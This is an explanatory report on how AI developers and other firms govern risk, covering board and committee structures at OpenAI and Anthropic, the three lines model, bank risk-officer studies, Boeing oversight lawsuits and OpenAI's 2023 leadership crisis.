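# Corporate governance of AI risk: what the evidence supports

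## How companies govern risk and what counts as evidence

Corporate governance determines who picks a company's leaders, who makes its decisions and who checks on them. For artificial intelligence (AI), it includes the board committees, risk officers, audits and published policies that companies use to try to keep the systems they build or use from doing harm. Researchers and regulators have recommended dozens of these measures. It is hard to tell whether they work, partly because "work" can mean several things and partly because the worst harms are rare.

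### Who decides, and about what

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, whom it can dismiss, and oversees management. The chief executive runs the business through managers and staff. Some of them specialise in risk, such as lawyers, compliance officers, security teams and, in some companies, a chief risk officer. People at each level of this chain take orders from the level above and should report back to it.

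The weak point in a board's oversight is the reports it receives. Directors usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. *The Three Lines Model*, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for people who check companies from the inside, describes two degrees of separation between a company's owners and what happens in it, since the owners rely on directors and the directors rely on managers. A board can ask managers how things stand, but the managers are then assessing their own work.

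OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have unusual boards. A non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company. At Anthropic, a trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

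The risks these people have to govern depend on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and their gravest risks fall on outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four such risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public; and loss of human control over a model. It counts a single incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Some of the danger arises before a model is released, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has separate precautions for research, internal use and release.

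A company that only uses AI, such as a bank that buys a model to sort loan applications, faces more familiar risks. The model may discriminate unlawfully, leak personal data or make expensive mistakes. The bank did not train the model and has to take much of what the seller says about it on trust. The bank's main choices are where to use the model, who reviews its output and when to switch it off.

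### One release, from the test bench to the board

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, is a published document that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When OpenAI has a new model more capable than any it has sold, staff run automated tests for skill in biology and chemistry, in cyberattack and in AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees from several parts of the company. The panel may find that the model has crossed no danger threshold, or call for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside experts. If the panel finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it examines a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger ones.

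The panel's requests for more tests may cause weeks of delay, but it cannot forbid anything. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. Stokel-Walker writes that in practice this means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone standing in for him.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, sits above the chief executive. OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. Stokel-Walker reports that under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee may halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Employees can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results, but they have no vote on the release. Shareholders have no vote on it either. They usually influence a company by electing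 its directors, but at OpenAI the foundation holds that power.

Anthropic makes this decision differently. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, company experts assess the risks of its models and draft a report every three to six months, with extra analyses for markedly more capable models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to proceed with any planned release. The board and the trust receive the report after that decision. Their explicit approval is required only when the argument for proceeding relies heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

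Anthropic's directors could dismiss a chief executive to stop a product release they opposed, but that would be a blunt way to do it. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such questions. A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure.

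People outside the company can also slow a release. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A delay may therefore have nothing to do with the directors, which matters when judging a board.

### The three lines model, and who is independent of whom

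Many companies divide risk work according to the three lines model (current version in IIA, 2020). The first line is the teams that make and sell the product and manage its risks. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), the first line at an AI developer would be research leads and product managers. The second line is specialists who advise and challenge those teams and set and check limits. The third line is internal audit, whose employees are independent of management, check whether the risk controls work, and report to the board. All three lines work at the same time.

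The model distinguishes risk specialists from internal auditors by their independence from management. The IIA holds that risk specialists, even a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, are never fully independent of management because their work is part of management's decisions. Internal audit must meet stricter rules. The board hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and budget, and meets the head of audit without management present. Auditors make no risk decisions and do not vouch for work they recently ran. By these rules, neither OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does internal audit, since both take part in the decisions an auditor would examine.

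Internal audit is a department with a reporting line, so a safety team that tests its own company's model does not count as internal audit. An outside assessor is a person or body from another organisation that examines the company's systems, controls or claims. Schuett wants AI companies to have both, but notes that outsiders may miss context, may not be shown sensitive material, and usually see the company at only one moment in time. Their advantage is that their careers do not, or should not, depend on the people they are judging. Anthropic rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company and wants to avoid those whose income comes entirely from work for AI developers. Its reviewers may publish their disagreements with a risk report, but they cannot block a model's release.

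The three lines model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%. Critics, mostly writing about banks, object that the specialists are too close to the people pursuing profit. Schuett could not find a high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. He did find some evidence for internal audit on its own, including studies that link it with stronger controls and better fraud detection.

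### Four things "it works" can mean

So a measure can be nearly universal while nobody knows what it does. It helps to ask about four levels separately.

- **Adoption:** the measure exists on paper.
- **Operation:** people carry it out.
- **Decision effect:** the company does something that it would not have done otherwise.
- **Outcome effect:** less harm happens than would have happened otherwise.

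A company's bylaws might create a board risk committee with five named directors and require it to meet every quarter. If the committee still hasn't met a year later, the company has adopted the committee but is not operating it, and someone who read only the bylaws would not know.

Each level requires different evidence. Evidence of operation includes minutes, attendance lists and test logs. Anthropic commits to commissioning an outside review of operation about once a year, and acknowledges that the reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures but do not look at results. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies need not publish much about how they govern themselves, which makes it hard for outsiders without such access to assess operation.

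Decision effect is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Giving up a launch is the kind of decision that could show such an effect. But to credit the board's committee, we would need to know whether the committee, the advisory panel or the chief executive made the choice, and whether OpenAI would have held the model back anyway. Outcome effect is harder still to establish, because the model might have done no damage if released.

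The upper two levels are the ones that matter to the public. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, made a similar point when he asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

### Better and worse evidence

Suppose the question is whether a measure reduces harm. The kinds of evidence then rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

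1. **Randomised experiment.** Chance decides which companies, or which teams within one company, get the measure, so on average the groups differ in nothing else. Schuett thinks such trials infeasible for organisational changes. For whole companies he is probably right, though a company could draw lots for which of its teams the auditors visit first.
2. **Natural experiment.** Something outside the companies' control does the sorting. If a law obliges firms above a certain size to have a risk committee, one can compare those just above the line with those just below it.
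3. **Correlation across firms.** Researchers compare companies that chose the measure with companies that did not. Among the 500 largest Danish companies, in a study that Schuett cites, closer adherence to first-line and second-line practices went with better financial performance. Perhaps the practices helped. Perhaps profitable companies can afford more risk staff. Either way the study concerns profit and not harm.
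4. **Case study.** Someone reconstructs events at one company in detail. This can show how a measure came to bite, or why it did not, but there is no second copy of the company without the measure.
5. **Interviews.** Insiders know things that never reach a document. They also forget, and they have reputations to protect.
6. **Expert opinion.** Knowledgeable people judge whether a measure ought to help, often without having seen it in use.

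Which kind of evidence is strongest depends on the question. A case study or a few interviews can settle whether a committee ever met, and a regression across a thousand firms would not do it better.

Correlations between governance measures and incidents can mislead because of selection, since careful companies adopt more measures. Imagine 100 firms, of which 50 are careful and have two incidents a year each, and 50 are careless and have six. Forty of the careful firms and ten of the careless ones set up a risk committee. Even if the committees have no effect, firms with one will average 2.8 incidents a year and firms without one 5.2, and a researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that committees cut incidents almost in half. Selection can also make a measure look worse than it is, when firms adopt it because they have just had an accident.

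Comparing units within a single company removes some of this problem but not all. Schuett describes a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared business units that had undergone an internal audit with units that had not. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. But auditors may well start with the riskiest units, where risk has the most room to fall, and managers' perceptions may differ from the actual change in risk.

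Rare disasters create a second problem, which would remain even if companies adopted measures at random. The US aviation regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) converts into one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Airlines build up hours quickly because their fleets are large, but there are few frontier developers. If there were five, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe in any year, and a measure halved that chance, the probability of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 61% without the measure and 78% with it. A clean record is the most likely result in both cases, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the measure works.

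Researchers therefore rely on less serious events, such as near misses and policy breaches, and on statistical methods that get more information from few cases. Counts of these events are misleading in a different way, because a good audit team raises the count by finding problems that nobody had noticed before.

### What fifty-one experts agreed on

Expert opinion is at the bottom of the ranking, yet much of the advice to AI companies relies on it. The best-known example is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. In the spring of 2023, 51 of the 92 experts invited took the survey, about half of them from AI developers. They rated how much they agreed that developers should follow each of 50 practices, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

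Average agreement was positive for all 50 ideas, with a mean of 1.39 across the list. Respondents disagreed at all in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. A board risk committee and a chief risk officer each scored 1.4, and an internal audit team scored 1.3. The least popular idea, that developers should notify one another before releasing powerful models, scored 0.4.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues is good evidence of what a particular group of informed people favoured in 2023. The researchers suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. Respondents can easily agree that companies should have an emergency plan when nobody has specified the plan, its price or what the company must give up for it. The researchers also say that their list of invitees probably leaned towards experts they knew. Half the respondents finished within eleven minutes. A quarter answered "I don't know" on enterprise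 risk management, a standard term for handling all of a company's risks in one system, and the researchers think that many had not met the term.

The survey contained no question about whether any practice had worked anywhere. Schuett and colleagues noted that, judging by public information, AI developers did not yet have any of the board committees, risk officers or audit teams the survey covered, so asking whether these had worked there could hardly have produced a useful answer.

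## Boards and risk officers in US banks and at Boeing

Banks had risk committees and chief risk officers long before anyone recommended them to AI developers. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit the banks all at once, but some lost far more than others, so economists could compare whether the better-governed ones did better. Boeing is only one case, but it spans several years. Its directors set up a safety committee after two fatal crashes, and less than five years later a panel blew out of one of its aircraft in flight.

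### How much power the risk officer has

In 1994, 40% of large US banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, and the crisis came anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, therefore tried to measure how much power the risk officers had. They studied 72 bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the assets in the US banking system, and collected six facts about each for the years 1994 to 2009:

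- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average one.

They combined the six facts into an index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that accounts for the most variation among the banks. This meant they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

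They then compared the index with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank, this was 4.7%. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average, its tail risk the following year was 13.2% lower. For the average bank, that would be a fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%. The difference was smaller, at 5.4%, when they compared different banks rather than the same bank in different years.

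Banks that scored high in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. How they achieved this is less clear. At first they seemed to have held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for bank size.

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint strong risk officers, even if the officers themselves have little effect. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for this if the bank's caution is constant, but not if it changes. For example, a bank may respond to a scare by cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer in the same year.

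To separate the two, Ellul and Yerramilli needed an "instrument", something that would change a bank's risk management but could not affect its later losses in any other way. They used changes at other banks. Most banks strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a loosening of US banking law. For each bank, they calculated how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs. This figure predicted the bank's own index years later, and it is hard to see how a rival's hiring decisions in 1999 could have caused a bank's mortgage losses in 2008. When they used only the part of the index that the instrument predicted, strong risk management was still associated with lower tail risk.

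The argument is ingenious but not conclusive. Banks of similar size may have moved into the same new businesses after the law changed, in which case the instrument would partly measure those businesses. The instrument was also slightly weak in the test covering 2001 to 2010, with an F-statistic of 9.24 against the usual rule of thumb of at least 10. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations are probably true, and claim only that changes in appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result. That seems about right, and their study is still some of the better evidence that a governance measure has any effect.

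They also found that few banks learn from a bad experience. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade and did not strengthen it any faster.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

A risk officer who reports to the chief executive must take bad news to the person whose plans for growth may have caused it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether this mattered between July 2007 and December 2008. They could establish the reporting lines at 85 US banks, whose shares fell by 26% on average. Other things equal, banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than the rest, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less.

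This result favors having risk officers report to the board, but it rests on very few banks. Of the 85 banks, seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. Bad luck at one or two banks could have produced much of either difference. Aebi and colleagues also had no valid instrument, so they could not rule out that some other feature of those thirteen banks was responsible.

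Their findings on committees are less striking but probably more useful. Across a larger sample of 372 banks, neither having a risk committee nor having the chief risk officer on the executive board made a detectable difference to returns. Among the 85 banks for which the researchers also knew how often committees met, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting in the year with returns about 5 points higher. These estimates imply that a committee had to meet seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one. The average committee met about four times. The seven-meeting threshold is unreliable, since only about twenty of these banks had a committee and a diligent board may differ in many ways from one that rarely meets. Still, the results fit the distinction between adoption and operation.

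After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Most of the banks above that size already had one, so the size threshold did not provide a useful natural experiment. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) instead studied what happened when banks added a committee at any time between 2003 and 2018. They found no evidence that the banks then took less risk or performed better.

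They think this was to be expected. Directors who serve shareholders want the amount of risk that is best for shareholders, and a good committee helps them reach it, whether that means more risk or less. Regulators may press for a different amount. Stulz and colleagues interviewed 20 chairs of risk committees and found that regulatory matters took up much of the committees' time and that many chairs dealt directly with bank supervisors. Some of what a committee does may therefore depend on having a regulator that engages with it.

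### What financial experts did on bank boards

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, performed slightly better at that time, and performed much worse once the crisis came. Reformers had also blamed the crisis on directors who did not understand what their banks were buying, but if that were right, banks with more financial experts on the board should have taken fewer foolish risks.

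An earlier version of the work, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), explains this. Minton and colleagues counted people as financial experts if they worked in finance, taught it or a related subject, or invested professionally. About a quarter of the institutions had no financial expert among their independent directors. Large banks with more experts kept a thinner capital cushion against losses, although they lent no more against property.

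Shareholders keep the gains when a risky bet succeeds, while deposit insurance and possibly a government rescue cover some of the losses if it fails. Minton and colleagues (2011) suggest that expert directors understood this and favored more risk because their duty to shareholders seemed to require it. They also suggest that experts may have been more comfortable with complicated products. Banks that wanted to take more risk may also have recruited experts. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans, but they had no instrumental variable and warn against a causal reading.

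By contrast, Fernandes and Fich (2009) examined 398 US banks and found that those whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share returns in the crisis, were less likely to fail and received less bailout money. Minton and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the banks studied, the statistical controls and the definition of expertise, which Fernandes and Fich measured in years of banking experience. The German evidence is also mixed. Banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the crisis, according to EconPol's *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024). But in a study of 200 regional cooperative banks, *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found that expertise was associated with more risk and no better performance.

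Financial experience on the risk committee raises a bank's score on Ellul and Yerramilli's index. When they split the index into its parts, a combined measure of that experience and frequent meetings accounted for most of the lower tail risk and the smaller share of bad loans in the crisis. Expertise therefore looks helpful in their study and harmful in the one by Minton and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli asked whether someone with experience sat on the risk committee, whereas Minton and colleagues counted experts across all the independent directors. An expert whose task is to look for danger may behave differently from one whose task is to help the company grow. This explanation is a guess, and neither part of the index had a clear effect on its own when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time.

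Calls to put AI experts on boards, like calls to put bankers on bank boards, assume that directors who understand the product will restrain its makers. The bank studies give no assurance of that. Expertise helps directors pursue whatever goals they have, and a well-informed director could favour a fast release if shareholders gain from it while outsiders bear much of the danger. "AI expert" could also mean either a safety researcher or a former head of product. It would make more sense to ask for experts with a defined safety task and a duty that extends beyond shareholders.

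Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more financially experienced directors had weaker risk management below the board, perhaps because the banks treated expert directors as a substitute for it. An AI company that appoints a famous researcher to its board still needs staff to run the tests.

### The case against the three lines

The crisis also damaged the reputation of the three lines model, in which business teams, risk specialists and internal auditors divide the work of managing risk. Under this arrangement, each group can assume that another is dealing with a risk. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It said that banks had blurred responsibility for risk, and that their risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the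 money.

Critics also complain that internal audit comes too late. Auditors mostly examine controls already in use, and by then a bank may own the assets that will ruin it. Risk specialists may also be too slow. Ellul and Yerramilli began with reasons to doubt that risk management would matter, including that traders can change a bank's exposure faster than even a sophisticated risk team can follow.

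The IIA replies that the lines are roles, not stages, and that managers remain responsible for the risks they take. Defenders of the model can add that many banks never put it into practice. A 2007 survey of 20 large banks, cited by Aebi and colleagues, found that most had a risk committee, but that most of these committees met very infrequently and had too few independent members who knew finance. This reply is fair, but defenders could make it after any failure. If banks with a lot to lose did not run the model properly, companies that copy it should expect the same difficulty.

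The debate over bank governance continues. *Bank Governance* (Becht, Bolton and Roell, 2026) argues that policymakers learned the wrong lessons from the 2008 financial crisis.

### A legal duty to monitor

Bank studies compare boards from the outside, whereas lawsuits can show what a particular board knew, because shareholders may obtain internal records before they sue. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, and any damages go to the company.

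The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company whose case came before the Delaware Court of Chancery in 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Honest but poor oversight does not breach it. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes Chancellor William Allen, who decided the case, as calling such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

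The claims became somewhat easier to bring in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The court held that the managers' dealings with food-safety regulators did not replace an effort by the board. It described food safety as "mission critical" for an ice-cream maker, a phrase that later cases adopted (Sidley, *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*).

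### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Shareholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed their claim against the directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had not discussed it regularly, and that managers had decided for themselves which safety matters to report to the board.

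At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true. They were never tested at trial because the parties settled two months later for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The settlement also required Boeing to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

In 2019 Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, one of several reforms described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). The committee came before the 2021 ruling, so the ruling cannot have caused its creation, though the threat of a lawsuit may have contributed. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) attributes the reforms as a whole to agreements with the Department of Justice and the Federal Aviation Administration,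 settlements with shareholders and Boeing's own initiatives.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of a 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet over Portland, Oregon. Several people were injured. Investigators found that workers repairing earlier defects had removed the bolts that held the plug, had not put them back, and had not recorded the removal.

Shareholders sued again, but this time Zurn dismissed the case, in August 2026. They had argued that the board had read reports of supplier problems, inexperienced workers and poor quality control. The complaint contained 95 pages of allegations about routine reports and presentations to the board over three years, which Zurn took as evidence that the directors were doing their job. Some of the alleged warnings had nothing to do with door plugs, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality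 and safety. Zurn reasoned that treating thorough reporting as proof of bad faith would punish a good practice.

By the shareholders' own account, safety information that had failed to reach the directors before the crashes was reaching them regularly by 2024, which is good evidence that board oversight was operating. The decision to slow production would be evidence that this oversight affected a decision if the idea came from the board rather than from management. Boeing introduced many reforms at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the committee contributed to the improved flow of information or to the slowdown.

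The door-plug accident cannot show whether the committee reduced harm. Counts of production defects and near misses per aircraft, before and after 2019 and compared with another manufacturer's, would be more informative than one blowout. Directors learn about a factory mainly from written records, and the relevant record was missing, so no reporting system could have told them about those particular bolts. They had general signs of careless work and could have acted only on those.

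Boeing's victory in court also does not show that its oversight worked, because the question was whether the directors had acted in good faith, and directors can do that while overseeing a company badly. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, make sure that problems reach them and get fixed, and keep a record of their discussions as they happen. The advice is sensible, but a board can keep such records without changing any of its decisions.

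### No ruling yet on AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A Delaware court did rule that month in a fraud case involving AI. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a company may be liable if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product.

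By the reasoning in *Marchand*, model safety should be mission critical for a company that sells little besides its models. A frontier developer would be in a weak position if its board received no safety reports, but in a strong one, even after a disaster, if the board had a safety committee, regular reports and good minutes. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems are often hard to explain, which makes it harder to monitor them and to investigate failures. Directors might receive many reports and still not learn why a model behaves as it does.

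Directors' liability also depends on what AI regulation forbids. Larkin and colleagues stress that directors may use their judgement about business risks but may not break the law. Where no law forbids a risky release, shareholders would have to show that the directors had consciously ignored a clear warning of harm to the company. The duty protects the company, not the public, so someone injured by a model could not bring a Caremark claim, and shareholders could recover only what the injury had cost the developer.

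## OpenAI's board since 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. They had the legal right to do so, but he was back four days later. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the narrower power to hold back a model, and there is some evidence that the committee uses it.

### What the directors controlled

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money and capped the profits investors could earn from it. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who opposed the company's later conversion, the non-profit kept control of the subsidiary's management and a right to all profits above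 the cap.

OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and investors elected none of them. Microsoft had contributed more than 90% of OpenAI's initial investment. In return, it had the right to approve some transactions but no majority on the board, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported from a trial where a Microsoft executive testified.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outside members provided the four votes needed to dismiss Altman.

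### How the decision came undone

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever later testified he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. The directors nevertheless acted suddenly. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they replied it was too late to stop.

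The reversal took a long weekend.

1. **Friday.** The directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive.
2. **The weekend.** Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The directors refused, and replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear.
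3. **Late Sunday.** Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.
4. **Monday.** Staff signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the directors resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
5. **Tuesday night.** The directors agreed to Altman's return under a new board. Of the four who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

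The directors controlled the corporation that owned the models and contracts, and nobody outvoted them or overruled them in court, but they could not make its employees stay. Microsoft ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and already had rights to much of its technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work without being bound by the non-profit's mission, and the non-profit would have kept a company with hardly anyone to run it. Directors with a duty to that mission could reasonably think that refusing to back down would defeat it.

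Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave much easier to carry out. The threat may have been partly a bluff, since moving 700 people would have taken time, but the directors had only days to decide whether to test it.

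### What the review found and what the directors said

Altman's return came with an inquiry by an outside law firm, WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion when they removed Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important parties, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

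WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety as a cause. Toner's account makes the two harder to separate, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot believe what its chief executive tells it. She told the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company, including its safety processes. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, responded by citing WilmerHale's finding.

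Testimony in 2026 partly supported Toner's account. Murati said that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, Bloomberg Government reported. A director who had voted for the dismissal gave evidence suggesting that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Both witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and the jury never had to decide whether their recollections were right.

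Toner also said the directors acted quickly because they believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he heard of their plan. They told almost nobody for the same reason, so hardly anyone was ready to defend the decision when it became public.

### A smaller power, and a second set of guardians

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. Fortune (2024) reported that he left it that September and that the committee, which had previously made recommendations, gained the authority to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns covered "the entire swath of safety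 and security issues", not only existential dangers.

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to change its whole structure to Altman's removal and return. Under OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, the non-profit would have given up control of the business and concentrated on charity in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the business under the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

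OpenAI accepted twenty conditions. The most important for safety appear in both the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company, and keeps its power to require safeguards or halt a release.
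- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must have no seat on the company's board.

California also obtained a promise that the company would give the foundation the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

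These terms are stricter than anything the bank studies examined, but apart from the exceptions just listed, the people applying them sit on both boards. They owe the foundation loyalty to the mission while also directing a business that investors expect to make money. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation owns 26% of the company and will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution.

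The foundation does not have exclusive power over directors either, because shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings, outvoting the foundation would take about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' votes. That is a large share, but more than nine-tenths of the staff acted together within a day or two in November 2023.

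When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory". He said there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

### When the committee has said no

Some evidence emerged seven months later from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, accused the company and Altman of abandoning its charitable purpose. On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

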